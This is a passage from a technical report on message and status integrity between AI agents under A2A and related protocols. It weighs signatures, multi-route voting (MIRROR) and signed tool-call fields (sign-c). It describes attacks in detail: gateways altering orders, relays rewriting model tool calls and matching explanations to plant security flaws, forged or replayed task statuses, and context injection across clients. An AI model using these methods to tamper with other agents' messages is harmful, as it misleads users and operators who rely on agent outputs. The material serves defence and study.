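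The signature also has to cover everything the model will read. An A2A message can hold several parts, and if the planning agent signs only the structured order, a gateway could add a sentence in another part without invalidating the signature. Ordinary booking software might ignore the extra sentence, but a language model may well act on it. Signing a link protects only the address, not the file it points to, unless the signed record also includes the file's digest.

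### Whether TLS already solves the problem

If the planning agent connects directly to the booking agent over TLS and checks its certificate, signatures are largely redundant, because TLS already detects changes made on the network. A signature would mostly add evidence for later disputes.

TLS doesn't protect messages between two agents from alteration by a gateway that stands between them. Lun and colleagues argue that gateways and message brokers legitimately end the TLS connection, so they can change what they pass on. A gateway has to read messages because it can't apply its owner's rules to encrypted data.

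Stronger logins don't solve this problem. With mutual TLS, the booking agent can be sure that it is talking to the gateway, but not that the planning agent wrote what the gateway sends. Many access tokens are signed, but the signature covers the token's own contents, such as the client's name and permissions, and not the order sent with the token. A gateway that forwards a token can attach it to an altered order, and the token will still be valid.

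### What the protocols sign

Version 1.0 of A2A defines signatures for Agent Cards but not for messages, artifacts or task status. The A2A Protocol specification lists eight fields for a message: its own identifier, the context and task identifiers, the sender's role, the parts, metadata, extensions and references to related tasks. None of them is for a signature or digest, and artifacts and task status records have no such field either.

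To sign a card, an operator leaves out the signature field and certain default values, puts the rest in canonical form, and signs it together with a short header. The header names the algorithm and the key, and may give a web address where clients can fetch the public key. A client prepares the card in the same way before checking the signature. A card can carry several signatures, which helps an operator move from an old key to a new one. According to Ghumare, version 0.3 added the signature field, and version 1.0 specified exactly how to produce and check its contents.

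Operators may leave their cards unsigned, and the specification recommends but doesn't require that clients check a signature. *Card Signing*, a guide to the AG2 agent framework, explains that developers have to switch on signing and checking separately. According to the guide, somebody who alters a card could send the client's calls to another host, drop a login requirement, or advertise abilities that the real agent lacks. Ghumare advises teams with time for only one security measure to start checking cards, because an unverified card gives them a URL that a stranger chose.

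A stranger can also publish a card with a valid signature from their own key. Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to give work to the organisation behind the key. Doing both lets the planning agent find the real booking agent, but adds no protection to the order it then sends.

Developers can add message signatures through A2A's extensions, which place extra data in a message's metadata. The booking agent can use its card to mark such an extension as required and return an error to clients that don't support it. Otherwise a signature may have no effect, because agents that lack the requested version of an extension are instructed in the specification to ignore the extension.

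*Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), an Internet-Draft from August, proposes an extension of this kind. The signed envelope contains the message, its type, a declared purpose and an expiry time. Agents exchange the envelopes in sessions encrypted end to end with the Messaging Layer Security standard, so a gateway between them could not read the order. That protects the user's privacy but would also stop the gateway from applying rules to the order's contents, which some companies will not accept. Internet-Drafts are working documents, so this proposal is not a standard.

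Some other protocols specify more protection for messages. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) lets agents sign individual parts of a message but does not require it. When Louck and colleagues tested an implementation built with ACP's software kit, they found integrity failures and data leaks in setups that did not enforce strict checks. ACP had already merged into A2A when the paper appeared, so the result is now mainly useful as a warning to anyone who adds optional signatures to A2A.

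CORAL, a protocol that uses a blockchain for identities and payments, did better at validating messages in the same tests. But in its public implementation, the gateway that delivers live updates had serious flaws in how it checked who was connecting and what they were allowed to do. Even well-designed message validation is of limited use if an attacker can log in as somebody else.

Louck and colleagues also credit A2A with signatures that protect message integrity, but the field lists in version 1.0 don't support this. They assessed A2A from published literature instead of testing it. The claim may come from the signed access tokens that A2A deployments often use.

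*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) describes A2A as relying on encrypted web connections, the login standard OAuth 2.0 and signed tokens. It contrasts A2A with the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which identifies agents by decentralised identifiers and encrypts messages all the way from one agent to the other. An agent can use such an identifier to prove that it holds a certain key without relying on a central authority. End-to-end encryption normally also lets the recipient detect changes, so a gateway could not read the order or edit it unnoticed.

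Their comparison also includes Agora, which lets agents negotiate their own message formats. Its designers assumed that the agents cooperate and did not specify what attackers it should withstand. Anbiaee and colleagues note a lack of experiments that test ANP or Agora against attackers, so the case for ANP's advantage over A2A so far rests on its design.

### Comparing copies sent over several routes

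Many agents lack the keys that signatures require. Lun and colleagues propose MIRROR, a protection that doesn't need keys. The sender transmits the same message through several intermediaries, and the receiver accepts the version that most of them deliver.

With five routes available, the planning agent would put the flight order in canonical form and compute its SHA-256 digest. It would send the full order and the digest over three routes, and only the digest over the other two to save bandwidth. A route might be one company's gateway, another company's message broker, or a connection through a different region. The booking agent would wait for a set time and accept a digest only if it had arrived over at least three of the five routes. It would then use any full copy of the order that matches that digest.

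In general, MIRROR uses *k* = 2*t* + 1 routes, of which *t* + 1 carry the full message, and a digest needs more than *k*/2 votes to be accepted. If an attacker controls fewer than half of the routes, and so at most *t*, the other routes form a majority and the original digest is accepted. At least one of these routes also carries the full message, because *t* + 1 routes carry it.

Suppose attackers control two of the five gateways and change $400 to $900 on both. They can compute a correct digest for the altered order, because a hash uses no secret, but the other three routes still deliver the original digest. The booking agent accepts the $400 order and flags the two gateways. With a signature and a single route, the booking agent would also have detected the change, but the planning agent would have had to resend the order. If the attackers control three of the five gateways, they win the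 vote, and the booking agent accepts the $900 order and flags the two uncompromised gateways.

A sequence number and a timestamp inside the message protect against replay. If an attacker resends an old order over a minority of routes, it won't match the message arriving over the uncompromised routes, so it is outvoted too.

Accidental failures use up the same safety margin as attacks. With five routes, the order still gets through if one gateway is hostile and another is down, but not if a third also fails. Lun and colleagues built in a way to replace routes that disagree with the majority, but an attacker who can slow down an honest route without controlling it might get that route replaced. They did not test this case.

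In the experiments, the Agent-in-the-Middle attack never succeeded against AutoGen, Camel or MetaGPT when the adversary controlled one or two of the five routes. In the test that raised the number of hostile routes, the attack always succeeded once the adversary controlled three. The researchers acknowledge that this follows from the design, so the results mainly show that their software works as intended.

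This protection depends on the routes being independent. Five routes through one provider offer no protection against that provider or anyone who breaks into it. If the five routes are split two, two and one among three providers, the order survives the takeover of any single provider. But two providers may rent the same infrastructure without telling their customers. The experiments can't show how common this is, because all their routes ran over one shared system. Lun and colleagues regard measuring independence in real deployments as the most important open problem.

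They also compared MIRROR with a language model that judges whether messages look manipulated. In the AutoGen and Camel tests, the judge cut the attack's success almost to zero. It blocked no harmless outputs in AutoGen groups, but up to 44% of them in Camel groups. In the MetaGPT tests, it stopped only some of the attacks, and the system used 35 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. MIRROR used no extra tokens, but it sends every message several times, and the researchers did not measure the delay.

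The comparison of false alarms unfairly favours MIRROR because honest copies could not differ on a shared system, whereas real gateways might reformat a message in different ways or drop out at different times. A judge can also catch problems that MIRROR can't, such as a harmful message that a compromised agent actually sent. MIRROR has the advantage against subtle tampering, because changing even one character of an order changes its digest, while MAST's small edits often got past a language-model checker.

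### Weighing the routes against the keys

Signatures are the better choice where agents already have keys, as Lun and colleagues agree. Signatures detect changes over a single route, even if every intermediary is hostile. The payment agent or an auditor can check them later, whereas MIRROR's vote is evidence only to the booking agent that counted it. MIRROR also exposes the full order to three gateways instead of one.

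Lun and colleagues argue for MIRROR because they consider managing keys a heavy burden when many organisations run their own agents. Somebody has to create a key pair for each agent, store the private half safely, give the public half to every partner, replace the pair regularly, and withdraw it quickly after a leak. They did not test signatures alongside MIRROR, so there are no measurements comparing the effort or delay of the two.

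They also worry about keeping keys in systems that are prone to leaking the text they work with. This seems manageable, because a separate program can hold the key and sign orders for the agent without the model ever seeing it. An attacker who took over the agent could still get orders signed, but could not steal the key. MIRROR doesn't help there either, since it would deliver the compromised agent's messages unchanged.

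The burden varies by agent. A booking agent with a signed card already has a key pair and a way to publish the public key, so it could start signing messages with little extra work. Signing is harder to set up for client agents, because the planning agent may have no card, and a popular booking agent may receive messages from thousands of clients it has never dealt with.

But MIRROR needs administration too. The planning agent's owner has to arrange access to several gateways, each of which will presumably require its own login. The booking agent must also know which route each copy came over, or one attacker could pose as several routes. Two companies that regularly exchange orders will probably find it easier to exchange public keys once. MIRROR looks more useful as a stopgap for agents that have to work through gateways before their owners have set up keys, and only if those gateways are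 independent.

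## Protecting results and files on the way back

The booking agent can sign an itinerary much as the planning agent signs an order. An order is a few dozen bytes that one program reads within minutes, whereas an itinerary may arrive in pieces or only as a link, sit in storage for weeks, or reach its final reader as another agent's summary.

The simplest case is a file that arrives whole. Since A2A has no signature field for artifacts, the booking agent's software would use an extension to sign a short record:

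*s* = Sign(*sk*, C(*producer*, *task*, *artifact ID*, H(*file*)))

H is the hash function. The record needs the task as well as the artifact ID, because A2A only requires artifact IDs to be unique within a task. If the signature is valid and the file's digest matches, the planning agent can conclude that the booking agent's key signed exactly this file as a result of this task.

### Results that arrive in pieces

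A remote agent can send the first part of a long artifact while it is still producing the rest. In Google Cloud's reference, each update has two flags, one for appending the piece to what the client already has and one for marking the last piece. It has no field for the piece's number or for a digest of the finished file.

Suppose the itinerary arrives as a list of flights, then the fare rules, then the price. If the gateway drops the fare rules, the planning agent still receives a piece marked as the last one, and the document may look complete. Signing only the contents of each piece wouldn't reveal the gap, because the two remaining signatures are still valid. Each signature has to cover the task, the artifact and the piece's position as well, and the last one also has to cover the total number of pieces. The booking agent could instead sign one digest of the complete file at the end.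 This is simpler, but the planning agent shouldn't act on any piece until it has checked the whole file. With either method, the planning agent can tell that it has every piece in the right order.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, list an "Artifact Chunk Integrity Gap" among 11 weaknesses in A2A 1.0. They used language models to turn the specification into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions, then searched it for attacks that would work even if every agent followed the rules and switched on all optional protections. Automated checks accepted 15 distinct candidates, of which human reviewers rejected 4. The researchers backed 3 of the remaining 11 with formal models. They did not do this for the chunk gap, but the missing fields in the data format support that finding.

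Newer designs can have the same gap. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype in which the operator's software signs a hash of each output, alongside records of who delegated the work. The prototype has no sequence numbers, so it cannot detect outputs that arrive in the wrong order.

### Files that agents store and reuse

Ghumare points out that A2A treats tasks as durable and that clients may request a task hours later. An expense agent might open the itinerary a month after the trip. A signed order can expire after five minutes, but readers must be able to check the itinerary's signature for much longer. The booking agent's operator therefore has to keep old public keys available after replacing them, and the signed record should include the date of issue.

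Someone could also replace a newer file with a genuine older one. If the user moves the flight from Tuesday to Thursday, the change gets its own task, and both itineraries have valid signatures. A hotel agent that receives the Tuesday itinerary can detect the substitution only if it knows which task is current. Otherwise, it can tell from the signature that the booking agent once issued the file, but it has to ask whether the itinerary still applies.

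*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes a similar check for engineering work. One agent designs a part, and another simulates it using a mesh, a grid of small cells computed from the part's shape. Before using a mesh, the simulation agent must verify that the mesh was made from the right version of the shape. A "completed" message from an earlier agent cannot replace this check, since an authentic, undamaged mesh may belong to a different version of the part. The multi-agent system is a design proposal that has not yet been tested in experiments.

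### Links to files

An artifact can contain a web address instead of a file. The booking agent might sign this record:

`{"task":"trip-204","url":"https://files.example/trip-204.pdf"}`

As with a link in an order, the signature covers only the address. Somebody who controls the file server could replace the refundable ticket's PDF with one for a nonrefundable ticket, and the signature would remain valid because the address is the same. The file may also change for an innocent reason, such as the travel company updating it after the airline moved the departure time.

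To protect the file, the booking agent has to include its digest (shortened here) in the signed record:

```
{"artifact":"itinerary-1",
 "producer":"booking.example",
 "sha256":"5b1e...c09a",
 "task":"trip-204",
 "url":"https://files.example/trip-204.pdf"}
```

The planning agent downloads the PDF, computes its digest and compares it with the signed one. If the digests match, the planning agent can conclude that it has the file the booking agent signed, whoever runs the server. It then has to open the copy it checked, because the server could return a different file on a second download.

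*Agent-OSI* (2026), a proposed architecture for agents that trade with one another, builds the digest into delivery. Its prototype marketplace identifies each result by a value computed from the content and includes that value in a signed record. Changing the file would change its identifier. The server can still delete the file, but the planning agent would detect the deletion.

A fixed digest doesn't suit a page that is meant to change, such as one showing live departure times. The server would instead have to sign each new version along with the time of the update.

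### Summaries

Suppose the itinerary runs to six pages, and another agent shortens it to "Nonstop to New York on Thursday, $380, refundable until Wednesday." The booking agent's signature covers the bytes of the PDF, so it doesn't match this summary even if the summary is accurate. Canonicalization can't help, because the wording has changed. The signature check fails both for an accurate summary and for one that leaves out a $150 refund fee.

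The summarising agent can sign its summary and include the digest of the itinerary. A reader with both signed files can then conclude that the summarising agent issued this summary and named this itinerary as its source, and that the itinerary is as the booking agent signed it. Checking whether the summary is accurate requires comparing the two files. Ordinary software can compare the price and refund status if the booking agent also returned them as structured data, but checking the rest takes a person or a language model.

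When results pass through many agents, a record of where each one came from can help find mistakes. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes a system that links each agent's output to the prompts, inputs and earlier decisions behind it. In its example from 3D printing, a user can trace a wrong output to its source. Detailed records can slow agents down, so *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) discusses keeping full records only for high-risk actions.

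Such records can also show when several results share a source. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* warns that reports from different agents may be based on the same mesh. Similarly, three summaries of the same wrong itinerary could agree and all be wrong.

### Unaltered, authentic and correct

A matching digest from a trusted source supports the claim that an artifact, such as an itinerary, is unaltered. It does not support the claims that the artifact came from the named agent or that it is correct or safe to open, though these are easy to confuse with the first.

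A valid signature is also evidence that the itinerary came from the booking agent, if the key really belongs to that agent. In Liu and Yu's design, the operator's software signs the file, so the signature identifies the operator that released it, even if text injected into a fare page determined what the model wrote.

Neither check shows that the itinerary is correct. To find out whether the ticket exists, the planning agent would have to look up the booking with the airline. A PDF with a valid signature can still contain malicious code or a prompt injection, so the planning agent's operator should open the file in an isolated program with few permissions.

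Provenance marks inside files have similar limits. *AI Identity* (2026) discusses C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records of origin to media, which OpenAI has used for DALL·E 3 images. The standard could also bind an agent's identity to the content it produces, so that readers could check which agent made a file. But provenance cannot prove that an agent acted as the person or company behind it intended.

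### Relays between an agent and its model

An honest booking agent can also sign an itinerary for the wrong ticket if somebody changes the instructions its model sends back. The program that runs an agent usually sends prompts to a model provider and receives text and tool calls, which are structured instructions such as "buy fare 12". Many developers send this traffic through a relay, which gives them one address for several providers and may be cheaper. The relay decrypts every response before passing it on. If it changes fare 12 to fare 13, the booking agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket and then sign an accurate itinerary for it.

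In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage such a relay could do. They assumed that the provider and the agent's software were honest and that the user had authorised the relay to read and forward messages. The relay could change which tool the agent called, alter the details of a call, add calls the model never made, or change the field the agent uses to check whether the model has finished. It could also rewrite the accompanying explanation to match the changes.

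The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of new-api, a popular open-source relay, with five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the programming tests, they used the relay to try to make the agent's code less secure without breaking its normal functions.

| Test | Outcome measured | With the relay's changes | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes for Django, a web framework | The patch failed a hidden security check | 69.0% | 10.5% without an attack |
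| APPS, a set of programming problems | The code had the weakness, among solutions that passed the public tests | 99.7% | 0% without an attack |
| Agent Security Bench, a set of tool-use tasks | The agent carried out the attacker's action | 89.1% | 42.6% with direct prompt injection |

The Django result comes from 60 runs. The altered patches passed the public tests in only 51.7% of them, so at most that share can have ended with a patch that passed its tests and hid a security flaw. The comparison with prompt injection is also imperfect, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Injected text works only if the model follows it, while the relay makes its change after the model has answered.

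A better model would therefore not prevent the first change, though it might object on a later turn. This may partly explain why the relay's success on Agent Security Bench ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5.

The researchers also tried the attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The relay changed one line of a fix, which reopened a security hole that lets attackers run scripts in visitors' browsers. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported that the fix was verified.

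It is less clear how many systems are at risk. According to the study's abstract, roughly 88% of mainstream agents work with such relays. Its survey started with the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a commercial relay. In 25 of them, users could in principle choose their own route to a model, and 23 of these (92%) accepted the user's own credentials or a custom address. The survey may overstate the share among agents in general, because the applications came from a relay's own customers.

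Accepting a relay also doesn't mean the relay is dishonest. Luo and colleagues cite a study by Hanzhi Liu and colleagues that tested 428 relays and found that 9 (about 2%) injected code.

Agents don't seem to catch altered responses themselves. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents stopped none of them without extra protections, and checks on the user's side only partly helped.

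### Signing the fields that lead to action

Luo and colleagues propose a defence called sign-c. It adds a gateway in front of the model and a small program, the shim, beside the agent. The relay stays between them and can still forward traffic, but it has neither side's private key. Each exchange has five steps:

1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it through the relay.
2. The gateway checks that signature and passes the request to the model.
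3. When the model answers, the gateway picks out the fields that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and details, and the reason the model stopped.
4. The gateway puts these fields in canonical form and signs their digest together with the request's digest, a session identifier and a turn number.
5. The shim recomputes all of this from the response it received and lets the agent act only if everything matches.

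The signature is therefore:

*s* = Sign(*sk*, (*session*, *turn*, H(C(*request*)), H(C(*actions*))))

If the relay changes fare 12 to fare 13, the digest of the actions no longer matches. The request's digest prevents the relay from answering one request with a signed response to another, and the session and turn reveal a repeated response. The shim also stores a rule for which routes require signatures, so the relay can't avoid the check by removing a signature.

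The gateway signs the fields that lead to action rather than the whole response, because honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing. In the tests, signing the explanation as well caused false alarms, while leaving out any field that leads to action let attacks through. Because the explanation is unsigned, the relay can still mislead a person who reads it, and an agent that runs code taken directly from it would need a broader signature. Optional encryption hides the body of each message from the relay but leaves the model's name readable so that the relay can choose a provider.

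The shim rejected every altered response in a replay of 353 attacks from APPS and 58 from Django. The best detector of suspicious content caught 30% of the APPS attacks. On AgentDojo, which tests agents on tasks such as banking and travel, sign-c cut the attack's success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 from 74.6% to zero. The agent still completed 80.9% of the users' tasks, compared with 87.2% without an attack.

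The checks added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took. The shim wrongly rejected none of 694 unaltered responses, but the relay in these tests only reordered fields and changed spacing. The researchers didn't test responses that a relay had reassembled from a stream or translated between providers' formats, so false alarms could be more common in ordinary use.

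Users of sign-c have to trust the model provider, the gateway and the shim, and both sides have to keep their private keys secret. The gateway signs whatever the model produces, including harmful tool calls caused by injected text. The shim must get the gateway's public key through a route the relay doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider or a signed installation package. If the relay's operator also supplies the shim, the operator could include its own key.

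Users can't adopt this defence alone, because the provider has to sign its responses. The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, on the relay software, so they haven't shown that providers are willing to sign. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes running the relay on hardware that shields a program from the machine's operator and proves to clients which program is running. Providers presumably wouldn't have to sign anything, but users would have to trust the hardware and the relay's code.

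## Authenticating changes in a task's status

Other programs act on a task's status without checking the work itself. When the booking agent reports "completed", the planning agent may book a nonrefundable hotel. If the status is "canceled", the planning agent may buy a second ticket elsewhere, and if it is "input required", the planning agent may hand over the user's passport number. An attacker who can fake one of these statuses can cause purchases without altering the order or the itinerary.

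A2A sends status changes in a separate record, so signatures on the order and the itinerary don't protect them. In the A2A Protocol data model, this record holds the task ID, the context ID, the new state and optional metadata. The state can include a note and a time. As with messages, there is no field for a signature. The record also has no field for the previous state or the update's place in the sequence.

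### What a receiver has to check

Suppose the booking agent adds the missing information through an extension and signs this record:

```
{"context":"ny-trip",
 "number":3,
 "previous":"working",
 "recipient":"planner.example",
 "result_sha256":"5b1e...c09a",
 "sender":"booking.example",
 "state":"completed",
 "task":"trip-204"}
```

The planning agent's software should accept the change only if it passes five checks.

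| Check | What the planning agent's software does |
|---|---|
| Sender | Verifies the signature with the booking agent's known public key |
| Permission | Confirms that this sender may make this change to this task |
| Present state | Confirms that the task can still move to the new state |
| Freshness | Confirms that the number is higher than the last one it accepted |
| Task and conversation | Compares both identifiers with its own records |

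After verifying a signature, it is easy to forget to check whether the signer is allowed to change the task's status. In A2A, the remote agent, here the booking agent, sets a task's state. The client can request a cancellation or answer a question, but the booking agent then makes the change. The planning agent should therefore accept "completed" only from the agent it gave the task to, even if it trusts the gateway's and a hotel agent's keys for other purposes.

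The check against the task's current state has to be fairly lenient. A2A never reopens a task in a terminal state, but the specification has no full table of the other permitted changes. A client that was offline for an update may also see a task jump from "submitted" to "completed". The planning agent should reject any change to a closed task. If it only finds a gap in the numbers, it can ask the booking agent for the current state.

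The digest ties "completed" to one particular itinerary, so a gateway can't pair a genuine status update with an older file.

### A forged "completed" and a replayed approval

Suppose an intruder controls the gateway and wants the planning agent to act on a false status. Different attempts fail at different checks.

| What reaches the planning agent | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| "Completed", signed with the intruder's own key | Sender |
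| "Completed", signed by a hotel agent that works with the intruder | Permission |
| A genuine "completed" from the user's trip last month | Task and conversation |
| An old "input required" that the user has already answered | Freshness |
| A new "completed" from a faulty booking agent after it reported "canceled" | Present state |

An approval goes the other way, from the planning agent to the booking agent, so the booking agent has to check it. Suppose the booking agent finds a seat for $310, moves the task to "auth required" and asks for permission to charge the card. The planning agent sends a signed approval, but the charge fails because the bank's system is down. An hour later the fare is $390 and the booking agent asks again. The gateway discards this new request and resends the old approval.

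The old approval has a valid signature from the right client, names the right task and arrives while the task is waiting for this kind of answer. Only the freshness check stops it, because the booking agent has already used up the approval's one-time value.

Rejecting reused one-time values would not be enough if the gateway had held back the first approval, because that approval's value would still be unused. To cover this case, the booking agent can put a new random value and the exact charge in every request, and accept only an approval that repeats both. It would then reject a $310 approval for a $390 ticket, whenever the approval arrived.

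### What A2A requires

The A2A Protocol specification requires an agent to authenticate every request and check that the caller is allowed to make it, including requests to read, cancel or follow a task or to set up notifications. The agent must run this check before any database query that could reveal whether someone else's task exists. It should also give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist as for one the caller may not see.

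Each agent decides who counts as authorised. A booking agent could let only the user cancel a flight, or let anyone in the user's company cancel it, and follow the specification either way.

MCP's Tasks extension, released in July 2026, is a similar feature without such a rule. It lets a client start a long job and collect the result later. According to the security company Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), the proposal behind the extension required servers to check on every request that the client may access the task, but the published text omits this requirement. A server can therefore follow the text and still let anyone who knows a task's ID read its result, respond to its requests for input or cancel it. Mindgard considers the omission an editing mistake and has reported it to the maintainers.

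Under A2A, an agent that needs permission in the middle of a task may ask a person directly or leave the client to obtain it. In the second case, it must move the task to "auth required" and normally explain what it needs. A client that is itself working for another agent can pause its own task in the same way, so that the request eventually reaches a person. But the protocol doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how somebody can withdraw it.

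*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, quotes a working draft of the specification that addresses part of this problem. Under the draft, agents must not treat a task's move to "auth required" as permission for anything. They also must not assume that a credential obtained in that state covers later messages about the same task, unless the agent's own rules, the credential's issuer or an extension provides for it. This would rule out reusing the $310 approval by default, but the booking agent would still need a way to recognise reuse.

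AGNTCY also points out that an A2A message has no field naming the operation the client wants, so the remote agent has to infer it from the text. A standard approval therefore can't refer to the operation by name. To fix this, the project sketches a signed permission that names the task, the allowed action, the affected resource and an expiry time. Its identity service does not issue such permissions yet.

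To receive notifications, the client registers a web address and supplies a credential, which the agent must include with each update it posts. As with orders, an access token doesn't protect the contents of the update. If the client registers through a gateway, the gateway can read the token and later use it to send a false "completed" update.

The specification is inconsistent about what the client must check. One part requires the client to confirm that the update concerns a task it expects and only recommends verifying the update's source, while another part does the reverse. Clients should make both checks. They can also fetch the task's state from the booking agent before acting on a notification. This stops a forger who has only the address and the token, but not a gateway that also relays the agent's answer.

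Agents must try to deliver each notification at least once, but they may give up after repeated failures, so a client can't assume nothing has changed just because it hasn't received one. An open connection gives better guarantees, since the agent must send every client following the task the same updates, in the order they occurred. But these rules apply to the agent, and a hostile gateway can ignore them.

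A2A does more to preserve a task's current state than its history. A client that reconnects to an unfinished task first receives the whole task, including its state. Version 1.0 added a way to list tasks. Before that, as Ghumare notes, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work. But the specification sets no minimum time for keeping a finished task, and each agent decides which messages to store. Anyone who may later need to prove when a task changed state, and who reported the change, should keep their own copies of the signed updates.

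### Weaknesses in agents that follow the rules

A2ABreak, the analysis that found the gap in how A2A sends long artifacts, covered the whole protocol and assumed every agent follows its rules. Lotfi and colleagues counted a sequence of permitted steps as a weakness only if it defeated a security goal stated in the specification and no rule of any strength prevented it.

The work had three stages:

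1. A language model read the specification twice, once for data structures and once for rules of behaviour. The researchers' software merged the results into 929 statements and checked them against the original text.
2. The 283 statements that described changes of state went into six maps, from discovering an agent to finishing a task. Joining these and removing duplicates produced the final map.
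3. Five separate searches of the map looked for missing checks. The researchers rejected four of the resulting candidates because existing rules already prevented them, which left 11.

The map seems to have made a difference. Given only the specification, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed nine attacks in two runs, and the rules already prevented all nine.

It is less clear how many weaknesses A2ABreak missed. Lotfi and colleagues report a precision of 73.3%, since 11 of the 15 distinct candidates were real weaknesses, and an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of real weaknesses that a method finds, and these figures imply a recall of 100%. That can only be true among the candidates A2ABreak itself produced. On 14 older protocols with known maps, the same method recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions. The A2A map may have gaps too, and the search could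 not find an attack that depends on a missing transition.

Lotfi and colleagues explain three of the 11 weaknesses in detail. They list the other eight only by name, type of threat and section of the specification, so it is less certain exactly how some of them work.

| Stage | Weakness | What A2A lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Independent confirmation of the skills on a card |
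| Discovery | Key trust gap | A firm rule on whose keys to trust for card signatures |
| Starting a task | Cross-client context injection | An owner for each context |
| Execution | Leakage after revocation | A duty to close a live connection when a client loses access |
| Execution | Artifact chunk gap | Numbers or a digest for the pieces of a result |
| Execution | Concurrent access | Protection against a task changing between a check and the action that relies on it |
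| Execution | Unverified notification address | Proof that the client controls the address it registers |
| Interruption | Wider authorisation than needed | A limit tying permission to the step that required it |
| Interruption | Identity loss | A record of which user and agent a request came from |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | A way to detect agents that are waiting for one another |
| Interruption | No timeout | A limit on how long a paused task can wait |

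The concurrent access problem can arise without an attacker. If the user cancels just as the booking agent is about to pay, the agent may check that the task is still active, receive the cancellation and then charge the card anyway. To prevent this, the agent's software has to lock the task from when it checks the state until it has committed to the payment.

Better programming alone would not remove the 11 weaknesses, because they come from gaps in the specification. A2A's designers could reply that they deliberately left such decisions to each agent. The researchers anticipated this objection and did not count a vague reference to the implementer's judgement as a deliberate exclusion, which probably raised their count. Still, two companies can both follow the specification and produce one safe agent and one unsafe one, and their clients can't tell from the Agent Card which is safe.

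### A conversation that nobody owns

The clearest example concerns the context ID, which groups related tasks into one conversation. Suppose a company's planning agent has arranged several trips for an executive in one context. The booking agent stores the executive's usual price limits, passport details and past approvals so nobody has to re-enter them.

A2A allows clients to start a new task in an existing context. If a message names both a task and a context, the booking agent must check that the two belong together, but A2A doesn't require it to check who owns the context. Lotfi and colleagues therefore conclude that any client with a valid login could join the executive's conversation if it knew the context ID. The booking agent might then reveal details from the executive's history in its answers. The intruder's messages would also become part of that history and could influence the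 executive's next booking.

One passage in the specification arguably covers this case, since it requires access checks for "tasks and other resources", which could include contexts. But the operations listed underneath all concern tasks, so a developer working through the list would not be reminded to protect contexts.

The intruder also has to learn a valid context ID. Agents often use long random values that are impractical to guess, although the specification gives these only as an example. Leaks are a more realistic danger than guessing. Gateways handle the IDs in readable form, and Mindgard warns that identifiers of this kind end up in logs and support tickets.

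The researchers demonstrated the weakness in a formal model and did not report testing for it in deployed agents, so there is no estimate of how many are exposed. Some products already add the missing protection. MuleSoft, for example, ties an agent's memory of a conversation to the user identity established at login.

### Proposed corrections and the response so far

To fix the problem, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the remote agent record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else before it reads the stored conversation, unless the owner has agreed to share it.

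To address the loss of identity, the researchers propose attaching a signed record of the original user and the agents involved to every authorisation request. The credential issued in response should work only for the intended agent and service, so that an agent in the middle can't keep it and use it later. To verify skills, a trusted third party could sign a statement that an agent has the ability it advertises. The client would have to get the third party's key from its own list of trusted sources, not from the agent's card. The researchers acknowledge that even then, the statement would not guarantee how the agent behaves on a particular task.

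They tested these three corrections in formal models. In each model, the attack was possible with A2A's existing protections but not after the correction was added. They have not done this for the other eight weaknesses or checked whether the corrections would work with existing A2A software.

The researchers reported the two findings they consider most severe, context injection and identity loss, to the A2A project. Its Technical Steering Committee replied and is working with them on the specification. No published version appears to contain the corrections yet.

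Developers had begun working on related problems in A2A's software kits by then. In March 2026, jmesnil (2026) changed the Java kit to reject messages whose context and task don't match. This enforces an existing A2A rule but doesn't stop a stranger who opens a new task. That month, amit-raut (2026) proposed an ownership check for contexts in the Python kit. By default, it would warn about a stranger but let the message through, so that existing agents kept working. In June, *feat!: add TaskAuthorizationProvider SPI for per-user task authorization* (kabir, 2026) proposed an optional way for Java developers to control which users can access a task. Optional checks like these help only operators who know they need them, which is a good argument for putting the ownership rule in the specification.

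### What formal analyses have established

Formal analysis tests a protocol's rules with mathematics instead of with running agents. Researchers describe the starting state and every permitted step in a precise language such as TLA+. They also write down an invariant, a condition that must hold at all times. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, for example, require that an agent's credentials stop working when its session closes:

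*session_state*[*s*] = "CLOSED" ⇒ *credentials*[*s*] = "REVOKED"

A program called a model checker then explores every state that the permitted steps can reach. If it finds one in which a session is closed but its credentials still work, it prints the steps that led there. This counterexample proves that the modelled rules allow the problem. If it finds none, the invariant holds for the model it explored, but that model usually has only a few agents and sessions, and a larger system could still violate the invariant.

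This work is recent. In December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, described formal verification in this field as "largely open". Three months later, *AgentRFC* tested five agent protocols against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. The gaps in A2A included incomplete session rules and no limit on passing authority to further agents.

In an expanded study, *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported 35 findings across five protocols, including A2A and MCP. They turned counterexamples into tests of real software where they could, and ran 80 tests in all. They concluded that only one of the five protocols enforced a security-relevant control in practice.

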